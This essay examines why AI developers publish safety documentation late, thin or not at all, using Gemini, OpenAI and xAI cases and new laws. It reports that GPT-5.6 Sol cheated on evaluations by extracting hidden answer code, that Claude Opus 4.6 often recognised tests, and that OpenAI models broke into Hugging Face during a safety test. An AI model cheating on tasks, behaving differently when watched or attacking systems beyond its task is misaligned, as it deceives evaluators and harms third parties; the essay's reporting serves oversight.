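# Why AI Developers Publish Safety Documentation Late, Thin or Not at All

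## What developers publish at launch and what goes missing

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a report on it, called a system card or, at Google and some other companies, a model card. The report describes what the model can do, which safety tests the developer ran, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. "Developer" here means a company that trains and releases AI models, mostly those with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Until January 2026, no American law required developers to publish any of this, so system cards developed as voluntary disclosure. Some cards have come out weeks after the model or without the results a reader would need, and some models never got a card.

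Leading AI developers made fairly specific promises in 2023 and 2024 to publish safety information, but both pledges left them to judge what they could safely disclose. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Google and other developers pledged at a White House meeting in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The report was to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It was also to cover dangerous capabilities, as far as a company could responsibly disclose them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to be publicly transparent about their safety evaluations, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive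 commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

### The documents and their readers

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), eight pages dated 7 April, contains the usual parts in miniature. After an outline of the model's uses and training come results on how often it complied with harmful requests and how often it lied under pressure. Then come dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of the tests have names and scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, the model scored 0.54 against a human baseline of 0.22. On AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, it broke the rules 30 per cent of the time. xAI's gloss on that figure is that the model "refuses most requests",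 and a reader who has the number can decide whether most is enough.

The card also identifies the checkpoint used for the results. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and it may behave differently from the version customers get. xAI gave outside testers an early checkpoint and took its own results from the final one unless otherwise noted.

The part of a card that deals with severe harm makes sense only beside another document, the safety framework. This is a published policy in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of danger. Those levels are capability thresholds, and crossing one triggers extra safeguards or other duties. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is a typical case; Google DeepMind is the division that builds Google's Gemini models, and it calls its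 thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the company lists the areas it covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- cybersecurity;
- machine-learning research, where a model might speed up the development of AI itself;
- harmful manipulation;
- misalignment, on an exploratory basis, meaning a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

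A developer writes its framework in advance for all its models, then uses each card to report how one model measured up against it. Google DeepMind puts full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July comparison of nine companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no published framework at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

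Most of the visible readers are specialists. The institute used model cards as evidence for the seven experts who graded the companies. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an independent index, covers 28 models from nine developers, partly to expose gaps in their reporting. Journalists, safety researchers and officials also read the cards. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that these documents are no longer minor supplements to technical papers and are now part of how developers account to the public for their models, even though they omit much of the evidence used to decide on a release.

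### Late: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research

A system card is late when the developer publishes it after public access to the model begins. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called the Gemini 2.5 series Google's "most intelligent AI model" and the release "an experimental version". On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published any. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after launch.

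Google's main defence was that the model was "experimental". Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that the company publishes its fuller technical reports only for models it considers past that stage. In a May revision of the card, Google postponed the detailed report until the 2.5 series became generally available. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate".

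The "experimental" label fits the release badly, because Google was already promoting the model as the best on common benchmarks and by mid-April was making it widely available to American college students. At launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that this was a "rather widespread release" for something marked experimental. Because developers control the label, they can also use it to postpone a model card indefinitely. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, just a footnote stating that Google released that model only as experimental.

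Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the delay. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until full release. Google's statement about testing before launch favours the second explanation, but the six-page card gave too little detail on the tests to show which was right. The difference is important because a company that ran out of time needs a different remedy from one that chose to wait.

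OpenAI had left a similar gap in February. On 2 February, it announced Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in *Introducing deep research* (2025) and gave Pro subscribers access the same day. It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 23 days later, on 25 February. The company says in the card that it ran its safety tests before the Pro launch. On the web page that presents the card, it adds that it used the time before broadening the release for more human and automated testing of selected risks.

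That is a more respectable explanation than Google's, because OpenAI used the extra weeks to run more tests. But paying customers still used the product for three weeks with no public account of its risks. It ran on an early version of o3, which was more capable than any model OpenAI had documented by then. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in the blog post *We're in Deep Research*, regretted the lack of "even any brief discussion of red teaming" (adversarial testing), which OpenAI could have provided at launch in a page or two.

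### Thin: Gemini 3.5 Flash

A card is thin when it lacks the tests, methods or reasoning that a reader needs to check the developer's conclusion. Cards vary widely in length, and the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, but length is a poor guide to whether a card is thin. The short Grok card includes plenty of information on biology but nothing on whether the model could speed up AI research. The Future of Life Institute criticized xAI's testing for this omission.

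Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, refers readers to the card for an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, for training data, hardware, known limitations, acceptable use and safety policies. For severe risks, Google DeepMind relies on a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was its most generally capable model when tested and reached none of the Critical Capability Levels. The company judges that Gemini 3.5 Flash shows no material increase over that model in the relevant abilities and is therefore unlikely to reach the levels either.

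The card gives no figures for the comparison it relies on. Readers would most want these figures for cybersecurity. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber, an early-warning mark below the full critical capability level (CCL), so Google DeepMind ran additional tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and concluded that it "remains below the cyber CCL". The company doesn't name the tests, describe its methods or give scores, so outsiders can't tell how far below the level the model fell. The same card promotes the model's strength in "agents and coding", skills that are directly relevant to hacking.

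The references in the Gemini 3.5 Flash model card do not supply the missing information. For more on the assessment, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which dates from February, three months before Gemini 3.5 Flash came out. That card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for some basic information.

Testing the strongest model in a family and reasoning from it to a weaker one is a sensible way to save work, and Google DeepMind may well be right about Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the card omits figures for the risks that the framework exists to address, while reporting percentage changes, to one decimal place, in everyday content safety and in the tone of the model's refusals.

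### Skipped: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro

A developer skips a card when it releases a model to the public without publishing one. OpenAI did this openly with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It told reporters that it would publish no safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models had beaten it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's evaluation had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would hold back a release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

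The most discussed case of 2026 is less clear. On 5 March OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card, and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for hard problems, without a separate one. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work, including biological research, and said they could find no public safety results for it. They believed the same of GPT-5.2 Pro, released the previous December. They had noticed only because one of them ran a biology benchmark on that model by mistake, which cost $6,000, and then found no published figure to compare with the result. They were embarrassed to have noticed so late, which suggests that few people read system cards closely, even among those whose work depends on them.

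Readers of the post soon objected that the Thinking card already covers Pro, and the authors accepted much of this objection. Pro is probably the same underlying model as Thinking, run several times with software that selects the best answer. The readers argued that if a model is safe however anyone uses it, running it repeatedly adds no new risk.

OpenAI's earlier conduct weakens that answer. In the GPT-5 card, it explained that extra computation can raise scores on some tests, and that it had measured the Pro version separately because the base model was already near a biological threshold. Google DeepMind also lists a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which likewise spends more computation on each question. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore belongs among the models whose cards were skipped, although OpenAI documented what is probably the same model under another name. OpenAI may also have tested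 GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results.

### What the law now requires

California was the first American state to make part of this custom a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), each must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and keep it up to date. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

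The law is more specific about when developers must publish than about how much detail they must give. The basic report need only state the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, but they may redact trade secrets. A thin summary can still comply. A late report is harder to defend. The statute treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An "experimental" release to the general public would be hard to fit within that exception. It is less clear whether a product like GPT-5.4 Pro counts as a new or substantially modified model.

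In November 2026 California was still working out how to apply SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) listed the level of detail required in frameworks among the open questions. New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI denied it.

The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a developer signs. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

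For the most capable models, signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model before it goes on the European market. In limited circumstances, they can send an interim report before release and the full one up to 15 working days after. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a developer can comply fully and still publish a thin model card.

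These American and European deadlines seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, but that some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

### Three explanations

People disagree about why developers fall short, but three explanations recur. The first is that companies race one another to market and leave too little time for testing and documentation. Reporters have described cuts in testing time. The second is that careful documentation takes skilled work, and developers would do more of it if customers, investors and governments rewarded it more. The third is that frank documentation can help competitors, supply evidence to people who sue the company and give governments grounds to intervene.

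## The view that launch schedules leave too little time

Some people who test AI models blame haste for poor documentation. In their account, a developer sets a launch date to keep up with its rivals and then has to fit testing, repairs, writing and legal review into the weeks before it. The system card comes last because it depends on all the earlier work. If anything overruns and the launch date doesn't move, the card comes out late or thin.

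### From the last checkpoints to launch day

Developers begin testing before they finish training. OpenAI, for example, has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. This saves time, but further training changes the model, so the developer has to repeat its tests on a later checkpoint or show that the earlier results still hold.

Outside testers usually work through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers often share one connection, and a cap on its use stops them from running large tests in the time before launch. When testers find a fault, the developer has to fix it and test again. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that staff reproduce each jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), counter it and retest. A late fix can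 also change results that someone has already written up.

Developers write and review safety documentation in the last part of the launch schedule. They have to collect results from several teams, check the figures and explain what the results mean for the safety framework. Lawyers and communications staff may also want to read the text, even when outsiders wrote it. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, used confidential information from OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account. METR considers such checks reasonable and changed no conclusions because of them. It published on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners, so the approval had to fit within the launch schedule.

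GPT-5's release schedule appears to have had little slack. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives dates collected from public documents with an AI model's help and some spot checks. OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That left OpenAI six days to act on METR's findings, retest, finish the system card and clear it for publication, although it could do much of this work in parallel. If the checkpoint had arrived a week late and the launch date had held, METR would have had to drop about a third of its work or deliver its results the day after launch. Even so, METR's access was apparently the longest on record for any outside tester of a recent model.

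A tight schedule can cause both of the main faults in system cards, lateness and thinness. Staff can put the card off if the company can launch without it, but if it has to be ready on launch day, they leave things out. If haste is the main problem, the release-day deadline in California's SB 53 should make cards more punctual but thinner.

### "Just days" for o3, six months for GPT-4

The best-known evidence of haste is a Financial Times article of 11 April 2025 about OpenAI. According to a summary by Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the company's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, and that the tests had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeats the article's main comparison between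 GPT-4, which was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and o3, which testers had days to evaluate and OpenAI was about to launch. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the new pace "reckless" and thought more capable models called for more caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no law made AI companies tell the public what their models could do, "and they're all in a rush".

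The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning its models, but had done so only with older, less capable ones. This means giving a model extra training on specialized data to see how dangerous it could become in expert hands, and it takes custom datasets and outside specialists. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. The newspaper also reported a former technical employee's objection that OpenAI was testing checkpoints and then releasing later versions.

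OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

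The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before launch, and it had fewer existing tests to reuse then than in 2025. METR, for one, also had more than a few days to test o3. miclchen lists its work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini as lasting 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's. Still, the accounts of eight people who know the process are good evidence that many testers had too little time. Automation also doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning, which OpenAI had apparently not done on its newer models.

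A year earlier, OpenAI had launched a model while outside testing was still under way. Red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI released it on 13 May. They had about ten weeks before launch, which was long by later standards, but testing continued for roughly six weeks afterwards, so OpenAI could not have published a complete account of it on launch day. Some of the later work probably concerned the new voice mode, which OpenAI held back at first. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left the company in 2024 after disagreements over safety. Windows Central took the Financial Times account as support for his complaint that safety had given way to "shiny products".

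### Testing windows in 2025 and 2026

Most developers don't say how long outside testers had with a model. The table lists some of the cases that miclchen found in system cards and evaluators' reports. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models, and SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
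| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, access 4 weeks before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
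| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These windows have not shrunk steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. But only METR's access to GPT-5 meets the standard in the EU's code of practice, which treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most severe risks. The list may be unrepresentative, because it leaves out every test whose length nobody disclosed.

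Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a short testing window leaving a gap in a system card. The card includes statements from two outside testers. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, had three working days and spent them testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other kinds of risk. It also found that the model could often tell a test from real use. Shown two conversations, Opus 4.6 picked out the test 80 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for Opus 4.5.

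Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had the same difficulty. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model's outputs repeatedly mentioned that it might be in a test, so good behaviour proved little. Apollo expected the new experiments needed to learn more to take a significant amount of time, and it decided to give no formal assessment. Anthropic launched without this evidence, but it published the outcome and told readers to draw no conclusion from it in either direction.

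More time would have been useful because capable models are getting harder to measure. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are an extreme example. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It doesn't blame the schedule, but following up on a result like this requires new tasks and more analysis, and a tester with a week has little time for either.

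By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days with a model where they used to have weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed short windows and limited access to testers' dependence on developers rather than to launch schedules. Companies let outsiders in voluntarily, Chan said, so "you have to stay on their good side". If Chan is right, a slower schedule might not give testers more time, because the developer would still decide how much they get.

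OpenAI can fairly answer that it now does more testing per week. It said it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly a month on 1,000 of them. Automated search works well for finding jailbreaks because a machine can try many prompts and check which ones work. It would have helped Apollo less, because Apollo first had to think of experiments that the model would not recognize.

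### The arithmetic of frequent releases

A developer with frequent releases has to start on one card before it has finished the last. Free Systems lists eight documented OpenAI models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The seven intervals between those launches total 56 weeks, an average of about eight weeks each.

Suppose that testing and writing up a model takes ten weeks. Developers don't publish the real figure, but for GPT-5, METR's part alone took most of four weeks. The average number of documents in progress equals the time each one takes divided by the average interval between releases. With an eight-week interval, that is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25. If releases were evenly spaced, OpenAI would always have at least one document in progress, and would have two for a quarter of the time.

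Actual releases come in bursts. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in February, March and April 2026. At one model a month, if each document took ten weeks, two or three would be in progress at once. The list also omits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR spent two weeks evaluating in November 2025. Anthropic was releasing models even faster by 2026, with seven on the same list between April and September.

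Overlapping work on cards causes delay only if the developer has too few people to handle it. If releases came every eight weeks, a single team that needed ten weeks per card and worked on one at a time would fall two weeks further behind with each release. If it finished the first card on time, the eighth would be 14 weeks late. Two teams alternating between releases would keep up. The pace of releases therefore can't explain late cards by itself, and anyone who blames it also has to show that developers lack the staff or choose not to assign them.

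The pace could still rise. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents can help with testing and drafting too, but people still have to judge the results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the same time that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

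### Models that change after launch

Documentation still needs work after launch because developers keep updating models, often under the same name. A system card describes the versions the developer tested before launch, so its results may no longer apply after an update. To keep the card accurate, the developer would have to rerun the tests and revise the text after every change that could affect the results.

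Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, compared seven models from five companies on 21 measures of transparency. Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* summarized the findings around the end of 2024. As companies moved to more gradual updates, they tended to disclose less about each one, which the group calls "documentation drift". David Robusto, who wrote the study, said that full documentation takes a lot of time and resources and is hard to maintain at the industry's pace. He also thought companies feared giving useful details to competitors.

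OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much upkeep a single card can need. OpenAI published it on 3 September and logged six changes by the end of the month. Two clarified sections on alignment, meaning how far the model keeps to its makers' intentions. Another corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. OpenAI had set up the original test wrongly, and the incorrect scores stayed in the card for 19 days. OpenAI also added appendices on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on always-on agents called dots.

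In the same card, OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, but notes that the figures for those models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. OpenAI also changes its tests over time, so a reader who finds different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in two cards may not be able to tell whether the model or the test changed.

OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a public log and correcting the card quickly, but the corrections also suggest that it had not finished checking the card when it launched the model. Still, the company built at least one substantial new test quickly. After its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI devised a test of whether Astra would attack parts of its surroundings outside the assigned task, ran it and reported the results by early September. A developer can evidently document new work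 within about seven weeks if it makes that work enough of a priority.

### The people who write the documents

Research on ordinary software teams gives some idea of what happens when documentation competes with other work. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed methods for documenting AI systems and 22 empirical studies of how people used them. Staff in those studies generally agreed that documentation was worth having, but many thought building products mattered more for their evaluations and promotions. The people who wrote the documentation were also often not the people who needed it.

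Under time pressure, the people writing the documentation copied text from existing documents, even ones that described different systems. They left questions blank when finding the answer would have taken effort, and they recorded what was useful to themselves but left out what an outsider would need. Those who put off writing until the end had often forgotten important details, and reconstructing them was slow and produced errors.

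The Gemini 3.5 Flash card partly fits this pattern because it refers to an older model's card. A reader can't easily tell whether this reuse was sensible or whether nobody had time to write a new section.

Staff often asked for automation, which helps with routine facts such as scores and settings. Winecoff and Bogen point out that explanations of why a team made a particular decision are much harder to automate, and readers often need them to judge possible harm. People have to write and update these explanations by hand, so the sections that matter most for managing risk are the most likely to go out of date.

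The review is limited evidence about companies like OpenAI and Google. Many of the studies involved laboratory exercises or model cards posted online by the public, and fewer than 30 per cent of the cards in one sample contained evaluation results. The leading developers do much better. They also have more money and could hire more writers, so for them a shortage of staff is partly a decision about what to spend on.

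The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives extra capacity in busy periods as one reason to use outside testers. But these testers are short of money as well as time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

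### Greenblatt's case against release-day requirements

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks a model's release is the wrong time to require transparency from its developer. Lawmakers and campaigners tend to attach requirements to releases because developers already test models and publish cards at that point. He argues that releases are complicated and very rushed, so anything that can block one comes under heavy pressure to be ready on time, whatever its quality, and safety researchers waste effort meeting the deadline.

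Greenblatt's other main reason is that the greatest danger may begin before public release. Developers use new models internally first, and someone could steal a model before it is released. A rule tied to release could mislead people into thinking that unreleased models pose no risk. It would also not cover a powerful model that the company kept for its own use. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument, since OpenAI's models did the damage during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm".

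Greenblatt would prefer companies to report every quarter, or at least to have some period after each release, such as a month, in which to report. A company would also have to report on an unreleased model if it was considerably more capable than its public ones and staff had used it for longer than a set time. Greenblatt would accept some delay, because it gives the company time to decide what to disclose and lowers the risk of revealing a coming product.

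The obvious objection to quarterly reporting is that customers would use a model before anyone had explained its risks. A model launched the day after a quarterly report would go without documentation for about 13 weeks. At its average pace, OpenAI would have launched another model by then. Google's 22-day delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 Pro drew wide criticism, and a quarterly rule could make much longer gaps normal.

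Greenblatt accepts that a report might come out after a model had begun to pose a danger. The public would then have to judge each new model by results from the previous one. That is tolerable if progress is slow and steady and safeguards have a margin, ideally enough to cope with whatever the company might train in the following six months. If AI started to speed up its own development, reports would have to be more frequent. OpenAI's figures on its use of agents suggest that slow, steady progress is already harder to count on, so a fixed quarterly schedule looks less safe than it once did.

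Companies may dislike regular reports too. One lobbying submission on the EU's code of practice objected even to six-monthly reports on how well a company was following its framework. It argued that they would take safety engineers away from their work to write redundant documents. A quarterly report might be less rushed than a release-day card, but people would still have to write it. Another suggestion is to audit the company's rules for when it tests and what it discloses, and whether it follows them, so that less depends on any single card.

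Greenblatt expected lawmakers to tie more duties to releases anyway, and conceded that this might be right if nothing else proved practical. The EU has taken a middle course. Its code requires developers to update their pre-release reports as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code also sometimes allows 15 working days for a full report, which is close to Greenblatt's idea of a month's grace. A short card on launch day and a fuller one a few weeks later would probably serve readers better than a rushed complete report or three months with no report, provided the law fixed both dates.

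Other proposals would give testers more time before anyone uses the model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes requiring developers to wait a fixed number of days before using a new checkpoint internally for anything except safety tests. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. It would begin when the company gave an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact model. An auditor could shorten the wait only to deal with a specific emergency. A company would gain nothing by rushing its tests, because finishing early would not let it use the model sooner.

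A staged release can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when only a small group of partners had the model. OpenAI had started with them at the US government's request and planned a general release in the following weeks. Most customers therefore got the model after the first card, and OpenAI had some time to add to its evidence before the general release.

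Developers could also move outside tests earlier, so that fewer fall in the last weeks before launch. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of giving outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot that followed in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

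## The view that detailed documentation earns trust

Extra time improves a system card only if the developer wants to spend it on the card. Many people in and around the industry think developers should want to, because a detailed card helps sell the model and makes its developer easier to believe. If they are right, a developer that publishes a thin card either has made a business mistake or has results it would rather not show.

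### What a developer stands to gain

A company choosing a model to build on has to guess where it will fail, and a good model card leaves less to guess. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) suggest this is how model cards became normal after Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed them in 2019. By their account, hundreds of models were competing for programmers' attention, and providers who supplied reliable information won trust while others lost out. They also report that, in their experience, organizations routinely give up on child-safety tools they can't evaluate. They give no figures for either claim.

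Anthropic makes the same argument about its own products. Its president, Daniela Amodei, compared publishing a model's limits and jailbreaks to a carmaker releasing crash-test studies, according to *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's safety-first image had assured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors', but also suggested that its constant talk of danger might contribute to distrust of AI. The crash-test comparison is a little generous to system cards, because car buyers can compare results from a test that many carmakers use, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests.

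Detailed documentation might also help a developer hire and keep researchers who care about safety. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* recounts that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and started Anthropic, and that seven more OpenAI staff soon followed. Amodei attributed the departures to trust and shared values, so they show that safety-minded staff will change employers but are weaker evidence that documentation persuades them to.

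In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to everyone with regular clearance. Those employees could tell if the public version left out something important, and the policy gives them ways to complain.

A developer needs governments to believe both its reassurances and its warnings. Amodei told Perrigo that if making AI safe proved nearly impossible, he would want "very strong evidence" to show officials, and that a warning wouldn't be credible without it. Many people concerned with AI safety already trusted him more than other executives because Anthropic had held back its first Claude chatbot in 2022, at a probable cost of billions of dollars. Publishing embarrassing results does more to earn that kind of trust than a card full of good news, which any company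 would gladly publish.

Writing the document may improve the model too. Winecoff and Bogen found four claimed benefits of AI documentation: it informs users about risks, helps teams work together, prompts staff to think about ethics and encourages better practice. Staff who have to explain a risk in writing may decide to do more about it. However, a company could get much of this benefit from an internal document, so the benefit is a weaker reason to publish.

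### The "race to the top"

Anthropic hopes that its example will also change what its rivals do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that it can compete at the front of the industry while accepting limits on itself, and customers and officials start to expect the same of everyone else. Jack Clark, a co-founder, made the commercial argument to Perrigo, saying "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money."

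Amodei described the problem he wants to escape as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An invented example shows how this could apply to system cards. Suppose a frank card costs its developer $2 million and, by raising public trust in AI, earns $1.5 million for that developer and $1.5 million for its one rival. If both publish, each earns $3 million and spends $2 million, for a profit of $1 million. If only one publishes, it loses $0.5 million while its rival gains $1.5 million. Each therefore does better by skipping its card, whatever the other does, but if both skip, neither gains anything.

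If buyers also reward the developer that publishes, any private reward above 0.5 makes publishing the better choice, again whatever the rival does. The race to the top depends on that reward being large enough, since goodwill towards the whole industry won't change anyone's decision.

Competition does produce some improvements of this kind. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of untrustworthy behaviour in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers complain about it, and once one company finds a fix, the other has to catch up. But customers are much less likely to notice that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, so their pressure may be weakest on the risks that safety frameworks cover.

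Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. Supporters can count this as a success, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance equally well. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which fits Dubach's explanation.

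Anthropic now relies less on setting an example. Under its earlier policy, it committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In the current policy, it cites a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused alone. It separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations alone.

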